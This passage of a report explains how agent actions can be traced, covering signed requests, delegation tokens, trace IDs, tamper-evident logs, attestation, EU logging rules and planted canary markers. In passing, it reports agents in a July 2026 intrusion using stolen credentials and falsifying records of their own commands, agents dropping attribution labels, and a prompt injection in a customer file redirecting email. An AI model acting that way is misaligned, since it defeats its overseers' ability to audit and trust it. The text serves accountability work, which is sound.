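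The companies can limit the damage by letting only the vendor see the match. The vendor could then suspend an account without telling the shop whose it was. A vendor that searches its own logs for a planted marker doesn't need to exchange files. A pseudonym held in escrow can also keep the deployer's name hidden until a legal condition is met.

The accuracy figures from hospitals may not carry over to agents. People seldom change their names or birth dates, and few people share both, but an agent's client string changes with each update, and fifty copies of one agent may share every field. A reviewer also cannot open encoded sessions to see which one mentions a dough mixer. A vendor and a shop could measure the accuracy for agents by repeating the Western Australian experiment with test agents, whose logs they could also safely compare in plain form.

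## Agent identifiers and what they prove

If Ana's agent had given each shop an identifier, the third shop could have quoted it to the model vendor, and nobody would have had to search a million sessions for a delivery note. One strong field would have replaced several weak ones, but the link would then depend entirely on that field. Anyone able to copy, steal or omit the identifier could break the link.

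### What an ID has to withstand

Chan and colleagues call the unique string in an ID the *identifier* and the other information its *attributes*. They suggest starting the attributes with a system card (a document describing the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving the system, and links to the instance's ancestors and descendants.

Different parties could see different parts of an ID. The user's legal name, for example, might be visible only to government authorities. A shop receives the ID while dealing with the agent, but a regulator might get it later from the shop's records. The issuer also has to decide how long the ID stays accessible after the instance stops, which matters if the dispute over the motors starts months later.

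For the shop to rely on an ID, four things have to be true. The ID must arrive as its author wrote it, the named author must be the real one, the ID must belong to the instance presenting it, and the shop must trust the author. An attacker can target any of the first three:

| Attack | Example | Suggested defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tampering | Someone alters the ID on its way to the shop | An encrypted connection |
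| ID spoofing | Someone invents an ID and names Ana's vendor as its author | The author's digital signature |
| Instance spoofing | A scraper presents the real ID of Ana's agent | Binding the ID to the instance's own outputs |

Instance spoofing is the hardest of these to prevent, because routine encryption and signatures address the others. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching verifiable statements of origin to content. A vendor could similarly sign the ID together with each of the model's replies, so that the signature would not be valid for any other reply. But the vendor sees only the reply, while the click happens on Ana's computer. A program there could obtain a properly signed reply and then take a different action from the one in the reply.

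An ID that withstands all three attacks can still contain wrong information. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, so a genuine link to that card would have led to a description of an older model.

Chan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user's agent starts several helpers, possibly through different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each helper's ID with the call record, and police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Police might also find them by tracing network addresses, so Chan and colleagues conclude only that the IDs would save time.

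### One signed request

The best-developed building block is a signature on each web request. The Web Bot Auth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a draft protocol for this. The draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), applies an existing standard for signing parts of a web request. The drafters work at Google and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. They argue that the usual alternatives are inadequate because anyone can copy the string that identifies a client, cloud addresses have several layers of ownership, and sharing a secret password with every website is impractical.

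Suppose Ana uses a hosted shopping assistant from an invented company called Errand. A signed order would work like this:

1. Errand creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory on its website.
2. When the assistant places the order, Errand's software selects which parts of the request to sign. These must include the shop's host name or the full address of the page.
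3. The software signs those parts with the private key. It also adds a header called Signature-Agent, which tells the shop where to find the directory.
4. The shop fetches the directory over an encrypted connection and uses the public key to check the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the shop logs the directory's address as the visitor's identifier.

The shop now knows that someone holding one of Errand's private keys signed those parts of the request. According to the draft, a valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. The signature also doesn't show which model ran, which of Errand's sessions placed the order, or whether Ana asked for it.

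The signature may not cover the number of motors, because an order form usually travels in the body of a request and the minimum signature covers only the address. Encryption protects the body on its way to the shop, but in a later dispute the shop could prove only that Errand's key signed a request to its site, not that the request was for forty motors. Errand can fix this by also signing a digest of the body. Someone who captured the signed request could also resend it, so the draft relies on expiry times to limit how long a copy works.

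The signature protects against a forged ID better than it does against the other two attacks. It does not prevent one Errand session from being mistaken for another, because the key belongs to the company, not to an individual instance.

For linkage, this kind of signature mainly helps the shop identify which vendor to ask. In the earlier illustration, doubt about the vendor cut the probability for one session from 7% to below 4%. If the vendor runs the agent and signs its requests, the probability returns to 7%. It goes no higher because a million sessions carry the same identifier, so the identifier's match weight among them is zero.

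### Whether a model took part at all

A valid signature can also come from an ordinary script with access to the key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes testing for a language model directly. A program writes randomly chosen facts into a long story and asks the visitor a question about it. The program knows the answer because it chose the facts, but the visitor has to understand the story to answer. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the challenges correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

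The test is meant to make mass submissions by simple scripts more expensive, and it may do that. It is weaker evidence about an order, because a script could call a paid model to answer the question and then continue without it. Passing the test also doesn't identify the model, the instance or the deployer.

### Software, accounts and running copies

Inside companies, administrators already give identities to running programs, called *workloads*. A common framework for this is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. Before a program receives a credential, SPIFFE software checks facts about it, such as which machine it is on and which system account started it. The credential contains the program's name and expires quickly, so the program doesn't need a permanent password stored in a file. Another IETF group, Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE), is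 extending this approach.

Workload identity could distinguish the wholesaler's fifty purchasing agents, but only if the wholesaler gives each one a different name. Administrators often give all copies of a service the same name. In that case, the wholesaler's log would be no more useful than the shop's for telling the copies apart.

OAuth 2.0 lets Ana authorise a program to use her shop account without giving it her password. The program has a *client identifier*, Ana approves its request for access, and the shop issues a token that the program sends with each order. The shop can then log which program placed the order and whose account it used. But if Ana runs two copies of the program with the same token, the log can't show which one ordered the motors.

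At IETF 127, a standards meeting in San Francisco in November 2026, the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed what a client identifier is supposed to identify. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that engineers have not always distinguished clearly between a piece of software and a particular instance of it. Sub-agents make the distinction harder to ignore, since it is unclear what a service needs to know about one that another agent created.

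Flanagan argues that services often need less information than they might ask for. Knowing which software sent a request does little to help a service decide whether to allow it, and the service can check that an agent has authority without knowing who granted it. This is a good reason to keep names out of routine requests, but an investigator still needs some way to find the instance afterwards. Errand could give each order a random session number that means nothing to the shop, then look up the number after a complaint.

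Using the same session number at every shop would let the shops combine their records of Ana's agent, much as they do with tracking cookies. Errand could prevent this by using a different number at each shop, a method called pairwise pseudonyms.

Many consumers skip these mechanisms and give the agent their own password. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that this creates gaps in accountability. NIST considers consumer agents harder to deal with than those inside a company, because a shop has little or no control over how the agent identifies itself. The FIDO standards group is looking at agent authenticators that can be bound to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage.

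NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding them to the person or system operating it. Short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials, and each credential should allow only a narrow set of actions. NIST then published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) on 27 October. It has not settled every basic question. In February, it asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisations. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026).

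### Registries and proposals without standing

A shop that has verified Errand's signature may still know nothing about Errand. Registries are meant to help. Cloudflare runs one programme for verified bots and another for agents that sign their requests, so a website can rely on Cloudflare's list instead of investigating every new bot or agent itself. But a company outside the list may struggle to get its agents admitted anywhere, which gives whoever runs a popular registry considerable power.

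*Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), another draft, would have each agent provider publish a card stating its identity, its purpose, how often it expects to send requests and which keys it uses. The draft would also create an official registry of the kinds of information a card can contain, not of the agents themselves. Because each provider writes its own card, the shop could verify that Errand published the card, but not that the stated purpose is true.

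Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so a draft's existence is not evidence of support for it. The IETF marked an early version of the signed-request proposal, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2026), as not endorsed and without formal standing. The Web Bot Auth working group has since adopted that draft's successor, which is not yet a standard.

*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes that every request carry a permanent Agent-ID and an Owner-ID. The proposal is part of the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP) family and was still an individual draft in June, with an expiry date of 3 December. The Agent-ID is a hash of a signed "genesis" document that names the owner, and selling the agent produces a new Agent-ID. The Owner-ID must lead to a record of a legal person.

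This would give an investigator nearly everything that Errand's signature leaves out, but someone would have to issue the genesis documents, check the owners' identities and persuade services to refuse agents without these documents. If the wholesaler started fifty copies from one genesis document, all fifty would have the same Agent-ID, since identical documents have identical hashes. The shop would need the draft's separate session identifiers to tell them apart.

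### How many agents identify themselves

ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that signed its requests. For 16 of the products, the index's researchers found no clear statement about how the agent accessed websites, handled CAPTCHAs or treated robots.txt, the file in which a site sets rules for bots. One product, BrowserUse, advertised its ability to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

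These figures describe products rather than traffic and are about a year old. One popular product that signs its requests could account for a large share of agent visits, and other companies may have started signing since then.

Unlike many agents, ChatGPT Agent runs on a hosted machine, so OpenAI can keep the private key to itself. If Errand sold a program that ran on customers' own computers and included the same key in every copy, any customer could extract the key and sign requests as Errand. To prevent this, Errand would have to give each installation its own key and manage thousands of them.

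The US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the federal government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). In its reply to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, described the underlying infrastructure as still maturing (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

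### Shared, stolen and missing identifiers

Identifiers fail in the same two ways as inferred links:

| Event | What the shop's log suggests | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fifty copies share a key | One very busy agent | False match |
| A thief uses the key of Ana's agent | Ana's agent | False match |
| Ana lends her agent's ID to a friend | Ana's agent | False match |
| Ana's agent gets a new key, and the shop logs only keys | Two agents | Missed match |
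| A banned deployer sets up a new directory | A newcomer | Missed match |
| An agent sends no identifier | An unknown visitor | Missed match |

The harm from theft depends on how easily an imitator can get the key. In the earlier example of a perfect imitator, ordinary log fields left the odds at 20 to 1, or about 95%, that the order came from Ana's agent. If only one imitator in a hundred would have the key, a valid signature multiplies those odds by 100 and raises the probability to 99.95%. If half of them would have it, the probability rises only to about 97.6%, and if the key is in a public file, the probability stays at about 95%.

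Leaks like this are common enough that NIST warns about keys left readable in configuration files and logs. Many services still use *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who presents them. The agents that got into Hugging Face in July 2026 found and shared such credentials. NIST recommends methods such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), in which the program must also prove that it holds a private key, so a thief who copies only the token from a log can't use it.

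When Errand discovers a theft, it can remove the stolen key from its directory. Under Meunier and Major's rules, the newest version of the directory overrides older ones, even if a key has been removed. But a shop that is using a saved copy will keep accepting the thief's requests and logging them as Errand's until it fetches the directory again.

Replacing keys regularly limits the damage from theft but can cause missed matches. Suppose an agent has its own key, replaced monthly, and takes ten actions a month. If the shop identifies visitors by key, a year's history looks like twelve agents, and only about 8% of the pairs of actions that belong together end up in the same cluster. The draft avoids this by using the directory's address as the identifier, since the address stays the same when the keys change. If the shop can't reach the directory and has no saved copy, it can identify the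 agent only by its key and will again miss matches when the key changes.

Chan and colleagues worry most about false matches. If people come to depend on IDs that attackers can misuse, investigators may accuse innocent users who lack the money or expertise to show what went wrong. Chan and colleagues recommend against treating an ID as the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation. In the case of the forty motors, this would mean checking that the session Errand finds under the ID contains the order.

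### Do identifiers bind only the honest?

A deployer who plans to defraud shops has little reason to carry an identifier. They can run an open-weight model on rented hardware, so that no vendor has an account or a log, and send requests that look like an ordinary browser's. The signed-request draft is not meant to prevent this. It states that an agent can abandon its address for a new one, and that the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, calls voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth ineffective because some of these agents do not identify themselves.

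Errand's signature prevents others from impersonating Errand even if no other company signs anything. Many harmful actions come from agents whose deployers meant well, like the one that ordered forty motors, and those deployers may be willing to identify their agents if doing so is easy and inexpensive.

An identifier attached by the deployer's software covers only what passes through that software, so it can miss an agent's actions even when the deployer is cooperative. OpenAI was a cooperative deployer in July 2026, but its agents attacked Hugging Face from another company's sandbox using other people's credentials. Those requests would have carried no OpenAI signature even if OpenAI's own software had signed everything it sent.

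The main reply to the objection is that services can restrict what agents without IDs are able to do. Chan and colleagues suggest that a payment service could limit how often these agents make transactions, and that a telephone company could require agents to have an ID to make calls. Governments could require banks to ask for IDs when agents move large sums. The precedent is HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol. No central authority forced websites to adopt it, but browsers began warning visitors about sites without it, and it gradually became normal.

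At present, agents often have an incentive not to identify themselves. In the cloaking experiment, about a fifth of popular sites refused a page to a visitor only because it gave an AI agent's name, but Anthropic's fetcher, which has a published address, still received most of the refused pages it tried. This suggests that some sites treat an agent better when they can check its name, although the comparison involves two different agent names and so doesn't isolate the effect of proof. Chen and colleagues conclude that until agents can prove what they are, a declaration "remains a liability". Some sites may prefer to keep out even verified agents. Flanagan points out that an agent that compares prices and never looks at an advertisement threatens some business models.

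Limiting unidentified agents also requires a way to detect them. Chan and colleagues suggested CAPTCHAs as an interim test, but *FP-Agent* notes that browsing agents can use their models to solve these. Classifiers based on behaviour do better, and averaged 95.8% accuracy in Xu and Li's experiment with 12 people, six bot set-ups and three agent set-ups on shopping tasks.

Even with that accuracy, a busy shop would wrongly flag many people. Suppose 5% of 100,000 visitors are unidentified agents, the rest are human, and the classifier is equally accurate for both. It would correctly flag 4,790 agents, but also 3,990 people, about 45% of everyone flagged. Instead of blocking them all, the shop would do better to restrict the risky action for everyone who lacks a trusted identifier or an established account, for example by asking for confirmation before accepting a large first order. The shop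 then wouldn't need to know whether the customer is a person or an agent, and it would have asked Ana about the forty motors before the order went through.

Strict requirements could also shut out people who run their own agents for ordinary reasons. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs for now, and say agents without them should still be able to use services. For self-hosted agents, they suggest something like Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates automatically. That would let anyone get an identifier, but a banned deployer could just as easily get a new one. Charging a deposit or checking a legal name would make replacement harder, but honest users would also have to put up money or give up some privacy.

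## Recording who asked whom, and keeping the record trustworthy

An identifier can show a shop which agent placed an order without showing who asked for it. If Ana gives her agent her password, the shop's log shows even less, because every entry names Ana, whether she or the agent acted. If the agent passes the password to a helper, the helper's entries name her too. A *delegation chain* lists everyone involved, from the person who gave the instruction to the agent that carried it out.

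### Acting as Ana or acting for Ana

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), or RFC 8693, is the main existing standard for recording delegation. It distinguishes two ways for an agent to use Ana's authority. In *impersonation*, the agent's token names only Ana, so the shop can't tell the agent from Ana. In *delegation*, the token names both Ana and the agent.

A delegation token comes about as follows:

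1. The agent sends two tokens to an authorisation server. The *subject token* represents Ana, and the *actor token* represents the agent.
2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Ana. Ana's token can include a field that says who may do so.
3. The server issues a new token. Its subject is Ana, and a field called "act" names the agent.
4. The agent sends the new token with the order, and the shop can log both names.

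If the agent sends only the subject token, delegation is impossible and the new token names only Ana. Even if the agent also sends an actor token, the server may omit the agent from the new token, because the standard leaves that choice to local policy.

When another agent takes over the task, the server can place the earlier agent's "act" field inside the new one. The outermost field names the current actor, and the most deeply nested field names the earliest. When the shop decides whether to allow the order, it must consider only the current actor and the token's main contents, such as its subject, and treat earlier actors as "informational only".

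This rule keeps access decisions simple, but it makes investigations harder. Recording the wrong earlier actor, or leaving one out, never causes a request to fail, so the companies may not notice the error until after an incident.

### One order through two companies

Suppose Ana asks Errand's assistant to order one motor. The assistant passes the job to a purchasing agent at Sparefinder, another invented company, and that agent orders forty from the shop. What the shop can log depends on how Sparefinder's agent gets in:

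| Sparefinder's agent uses | Customer in the log | Current agent | Earlier agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's password | Ana | None | None |
| A token exchange without an actor token | Ana | None | None |
| A token exchange with both tokens | Ana | Sparefinder's | Errand's, if the server keeps the history |
| Sparefinder's own shop account | Sparefinder | Unknown | None |

When Sparefinder uses its own account, the shop's records don't link the order to Ana or Errand, and Sparefinder is the only source for whose order it was.

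Token exchange works best if both companies use an authorisation server that recognises their tokens. The standard doesn't say which companies a server should trust. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that it also has no common rules for preserving, extending and checking a chain of actors over several exchanges. Their draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, proposes six sets of rules, including versions that disclose the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), addresses the lack of a consistent way to describe actors in different kinds of token, or to mark what type of entity each actor is.

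As with workload identities, even a complete chain singles out an instance only if each session has its own name.

Withdrawing permission can also fail to stop the last agent in the chain. Under Jones's standard, a token exchange is a one-time event that doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one. If Ana cancels Errand's access, Sparefinder's token may keep working until it expires, and the log would list her as the customer for an order she no longer authorised.

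Within one company, an administrator can require every agent to pass on the delegation chain. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, and contrast it with federated governance, in which several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment but none controls every agent. Errand and Sparefinder could include delegation records in such an agreement. On the open internet, an agent may deal with a company that hasn't agreed to any such rules.

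### Identifiers that travel with a request

Software engineers already use *trace identifiers* to follow a request through many programs. Under W3C Trace Context, a web standard, the first program creates a random 128-bit trace ID and sends it in a header. Each program passes the trace ID on, together with a parent ID for the step that led to the request. If Errand, Sparefinder and the shop all log these values, an investigator can find the three entries by searching for the trace ID. The parent IDs also show which step caused which, even if the companies' clocks disagree.

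A trace ID gives separate logs the shared key that record linkage lacks, although anyone who sees the ID can copy it. The tracing standard also lets a service at the edge of a company's network replace an incoming ID with a new one. Unless the company logs both IDs, investigators can't use them to connect the records from before and after the change.

A trace ID doesn't identify anyone. In the Chinese-language technical post *Day 26｜Agent 做錯事後，Audit Log 應該記 Prompt 還是 Action？*, r00t4dog (2026) warns that it also doesn't prove that someone authorised an action or that the record is unaltered. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose extending trace context to include identity, delegation and the permissions in force.

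That would also make surveillance easier. A shared trace ID lets services combine their records, and a chain that travels with the request shows each service who took part earlier. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain at a company's boundary with an opaque identifier that only the originating company can look up.

The software that connects agents to tools often leaves tracing to each company. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has become the usual way to connect agents to a company's data and systems, but Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that it lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. MCP's July 2026 release lets a company decide centrally which agents may use which systems. This helps prevent unwanted access, but a list of permissions doesn't show what an agent did.

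### An agent's session in a cloud log

The coding agents Amp, Claude Code and Codex already put a session or thread ID into *environment variables*, settings that a program passes to any program it starts. In *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, Steele (2026) used these variables to make an agent's session appear in CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon Web Services (AWS).

The demonstration, which Steele published on 1 December, works like this:

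1. An agent on an engineer's laptop starts a command that needs access to AWS.
2. Steele's program looks for an agent's variables and reports what it finds to an identity server.
3. App Attest, a feature of macOS 27, lets the server verify that the report came from an unmodified copy of the program.
4. The server issues a signed token that names the person, the agent and the session.
5. AWS accepts the token and copies those details into CloudTrail.

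The resulting entry records the user ("aidan"), the agent ("amp"), the agent's thread ID and the laptop's serial number. If a storage folder later goes missing, an administrator can use the entry to find the conversation in which the agent deleted it. Such an entry is much more precise than a signature that identifies only the company behind an agent.

However, the label depends on the variables. Steele calls the detection "best-effort" because an agent could start a command without them and hide its connection to it. CloudTrail would then attribute the action to the engineer alone. App Attest confirms that the right program made the report, but that program can work as intended and still miss the agent.

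Steele also suggests using the label to deny agents access to files that humans may open, but an agent could get around this by dropping its label. The demonstration is better suited to its main purpose of helping administrators understand what cooperative agents did. It also requires one organisation to control the laptops, the identity server and the AWS account, so it wouldn't help a shop trace an order from a stranger.

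### Detecting changes to a log

Suppose Sparefinder's log shows that its agent ordered forty motors, and an employee later changes the number to four. In a *hash-chained* log, each entry has a hash calculated from its own content and the hash of the entry before:

hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Changing the number changes that entry's hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate every later hash. At a million hashes a second, this takes ten seconds for ten million entries. A hash chain therefore gives little protection against anyone who can rewrite the whole log.

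An outside witness makes it much harder for an employee to rewrite the log undetected. If Sparefinder sends its latest hash to another organisation every hour, a rewritten log will conflict with the hashes that organisation holds. The employee can change only the entries added since the last hash was sent without being detected.

A *transparency log* is a more elaborate witness. It accepts new records but no changes to existing ones, and issues a signed receipt for each record. It can arrange the records' hashes in a tree, so that proving that one record is among a million takes only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Auditors can also compare the versions of the log they each receive, to check whether its owner is showing them different ones.

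Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend registering important records with a transparency log before they leave the system that produced them, and using several logs where one might be compromised. A company can submit a hash and keep the content private, but the registration still reveals that something happened at that time. *IETF Agent Audit Trail* (Cowper, 2026) describes an individual IETF draft on agent audit records that also includes hash chaining. That draft was due to expire on 29 September.

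### Evidence from the hardware

*Hardware attestation* provides evidence about the software that wrote a record. Typically, a security component in the computer hashes a program, then signs the hash with a key that the program can't read. A verifier compares the hash with that of an approved version. If Sparefinder had replaced its logging software with a version that leaves out large orders, the hashes would differ.

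On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation took on Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE), a specification for such records. The security company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a TRACE record covers the environment in which an agent ran, its software, the policies applied, the types of data involved and the tools it used. The specification combines existing IETF work on attestation and transparency logs instead of defining new methods for each.

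TRACE's reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. Download counts include automated installations, so they don't measure how many companies produce TRACE records.

An attested TRACE record could show that approved software sent an order for forty motors, but not that Ana wanted forty or what the shop did with the order. OPAQUE's chief executive therefore overstated what TRACE could do when telling reporters that it could "prove what they actually did", referring to AI agents.

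OPAQUE cites the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason to adopt TRACE. Attested records on OpenAI's machines might have shown which agent issued which command. But the agents worked from another company's sandbox, which would also have needed attestation to prove what ran there.

### Why an intact log can be wrong

A hash chain with a witness can show that nobody changed an entry after writing it, but the entry may have been false from the start. In Steele's case, an agent without its variables would produce an unaltered record that attributes to a human something the human never did. Agents in the July 2026 intrusion sometimes falsified the records of their own commands, and hashing those transcripts immediately would have preserved the false versions. A hash also can't reveal an action that the software never logged.

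Log entries can also be true and still explain very little. In an example by r00t4dog, a customer service agent works for a user, Alice. One entry contains the request to handle order 4821, and another records that a shared account sent an email. Between the two events, a hidden instruction in a customer file replaced the recipient with an outside address. Neither entry shows which agent instance chose the address or whether Alice had allowed it to send email.

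Kühlewind and Birkholz want every party to record its own part of an interaction. The user's software would record requests and approvals, agents would record actions and delegations, and services would record requests as they arrived. Another type of record, for permission changes, would let an auditor reconstruct what an agent was allowed to do at any moment.

Separate records make some lies easier to detect. If Sparefinder claims that its agent ordered four motors, the shop's record of forty contradicts it. But if Errand's log shows a request for one motor and Sparefinder's shows a request for forty, an investigator knows only that at least one log is wrong. A signed request would help more than either log. If Errand had signed it and Sparefinder had kept the signed copy, neither company could plausibly change the number later, unless someone had stolen Errand's key.

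The architecture's designers acknowledge that it can't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude, and that it doesn't address whether the model behind the agent is aligned.

### The AUDIT session

The proposed standards work behind this architecture is called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). In the meeting request of the same name, Kühlewind (2026) argued that existing logs, traces and authorisation records each capture part of an event but lack a common way to connect the parts across organisations. The work would require a new data model for records, as well as extensions to HTTP, the web's basic protocol, and possibly to OAuth.

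The IETF held a "birds of a feather" session on AUDIT at its San Francisco meeting in November 2026 to discuss whether to start a working group. The agenda set aside 90 minutes, including 40 for the proposed charter, and excluded presentations of draft solutions. The architecture is still an individual draft, and the field names in its examples are placeholders, so companies can't yet adopt AUDIT as a common log format.

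Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, notes that internet engineers have worked on delegation and accountability for decades, and that agents bring back the unsolved parts at greater speed and scale. There are also many competing proposals. Flanagan describes two independent ones for authorising agents, both called AAuth.

### Clocks and retention

Clock errors build up steadily and can hide true matches. A clock that runs 20 parts per million fast gains about 1.7 seconds a day, or 12 seconds a week. Companies can correct this by regularly synchronising with a reference clock and recording the size of each correction.

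A hash chain shows the order of the entries but not when anyone wrote them. A witness's dated receipt proves that an entry existed by a certain time. If the company also copies each receipt into the chain, the entries after it must have been written later than the receipt. This gives an investigator a reliable range of times for an entry, even if the company's clock is wrong.

None of this helps if the records no longer exist. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) gives 30 days as OpenAI's published default retention period for its API, and customers with zero-retention terms have no vendor copy. If Ana first notices the charge for forty motors after five weeks, the vendor's copy may be gone. A surviving hash could confirm that someone else's copy is genuine, but it can't restore the text.

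Darinor recommends that deployers keep their own trail in storage that the agent can't rewrite. The software around the model is the best place to collect this trail, because that software handles everything the model is about to read and every tool call before it runs. A deployer in a dispute may have a reason to edit the trail, so an outside witness would make it more convincing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

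The EU AI Act sets logging requirements for high-risk systems. It defines the *provider* as the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the *deployer* as anyone who uses the system professionally.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
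| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The retention periods can be longer if a system's purpose requires it, and other laws can change them. The logs must help identify risks and major modifications, and help monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, *Article 12* also requires the logs to show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

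These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that buys bakery equipment would probably not count as high-risk.

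None of the three articles requires logs that different organisations can join, whether through a shared trace ID, a delegation chain or a common format. The guide *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Suppose a recruitment agent hands a background check to an agent at another company. Both companies could keep lawful logs for six months and still have no identifier in common. The model vendor might delete its record after 30 days if it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment system.

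Technical standards could fill part of this gap. The Act relies on them for much of its detail, and the European Union cited delays in preparing them as one reason for changing the timetable. A logging standard could still call for companies to record the trace ID and delegation chain they receive, but the Act doesn't require the standard to do so.

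## Finding the responsible account with planted markers

When two logs share no identifier, an investigator may be able to put one into both. Suppose Ana's agent keeps emailing the second shop every few minutes, asking it to match the price. The shop could reply with an invented quote reference, such as Q-83KX-2M71. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the reference appears in the vendor's log next to Ana's account. The shop can then ask the vendor to search for that reference.

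Chocron and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol. They call the planted markers *canaries*.

### From a planted reply to an account

The protocol involves a victim, an agent, its deployer, a model vendor and an *authority*, which is an organisation entitled to request searches. The authority could be the police, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company. It works on the victim's behalf as follows:

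1. The authority works out what the agent reads and plants a marker there.
2. It notes when the agent read the marker, then sends the marker and a short time window to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the inputs of all sessions that were active in that window.
4. The vendor ranks the matching sessions. It can warn, throttle or suspend an account itself, or return the candidates to the authority for investigation or legal process.

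Planting a marker is easy if the agent accepts messages. If the agent chooses whom to contact, the authority has to predict whom it will contact next. For example, if an agent is working through a company's staff list, the authority could put a marker in the mailbox of the next employee on the list. A wrong guess causes a missed match but not a false one, because the agent never reads the marker.

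A marker can also separate the wholesaler's fifty identical copies, because only one of them reads a particular reply.

However, a match shows only that a session read the marker, which doesn't prove that the session did the harm. If Ana's agent forwards the shop's reply to her business partner's agent, both sessions will contain the reference. A marker on a public page could end up in hundreds of unrelated sessions, unless the site gives each visitor a different one.

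The protocol needs no cooperation from the deployer, but it relies on the vendor to search honestly, keep sessions tied to the right accounts and not warn the deployer. These assumptions are weakest when the vendor is also the deployer, as OpenAI was in July 2026.

### Exact strings and meanings

The quote reference is an *exact-string* marker. A filename, a case number, or any long passage that appears in only one session in the window would also work. A shop that kept a copy of what it sent an agent may therefore be able to request a search without having planted a marker.

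When deployers didn't interfere, searching for exact strings recovered every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a hacking exercise. Some markers on web pages were lost because ordinary software strips or summarises a page before it reaches the model. When a language model did the summarising, the visible markers reported by Chocron and colleagues still got through more than 60% of the time.

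The search also takes little compute. In a benchmark with up to 13,000 documents, search time grew in proportion to the number of documents. The vendor has to search only the logged sessions in the time window.

Exact strings can fail by accident, for example when speech-recognition software mishears a code or an agent shortens an old message to save space. A *meaning-based* marker is a property of the content that survives these changes, such as a caller's mood, the topic of a conversation or the purpose of a web page. The vendor looks for it with a classifier.

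Many callers are angry, so a single property like anger can't identify the responsible one. The authority therefore draws k properties at random from a longer list and keeps the selection secret until it contacts the vendor. A session matches if the classifier finds at least m of those k properties in it. A list of 30 properties allows 142,506 different selections of five.

Raising m, the number of planted properties required for a match, reduces false matches but misses more marked sessions. Suppose the classifier detects each planted property in 90% of marked sessions and falsely reports it in 10% of unrelated ones, with each result independent of the others. Requiring at least three of the five properties would find 99% of marked sessions and falsely match 0.9% of unrelated ones. Requiring all five would cut false matches to 0.001% but find only 59% of marked sessions.

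### Tests on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises

Chocron and colleagues tested meaning-based markers in three settings.

A small language model wrote 200,000 twelve-turn conversations between a user and an assistant, covering 41 everyday scenarios. The markers were writing patterns that the model worked into the user's messages. About 180,000 unmarked conversations were used to measure false positives.

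The web test used 10,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and about 200,000 unmarked pages for comparison. A model rewrote the pages to give them properties such as the style of a local business or a news site.

In the hacking test, a purpose-built agent tried to break into fifteen small practice websites and find a hidden piece of text. The team measured false positives on just 150 unmarked sessions.

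The table gives the results with five markers. *Recovery* is the share of marked sessions or pages that matched. The last two columns show recovery in two tests with an uncooperative deployer, one milder and one harder.

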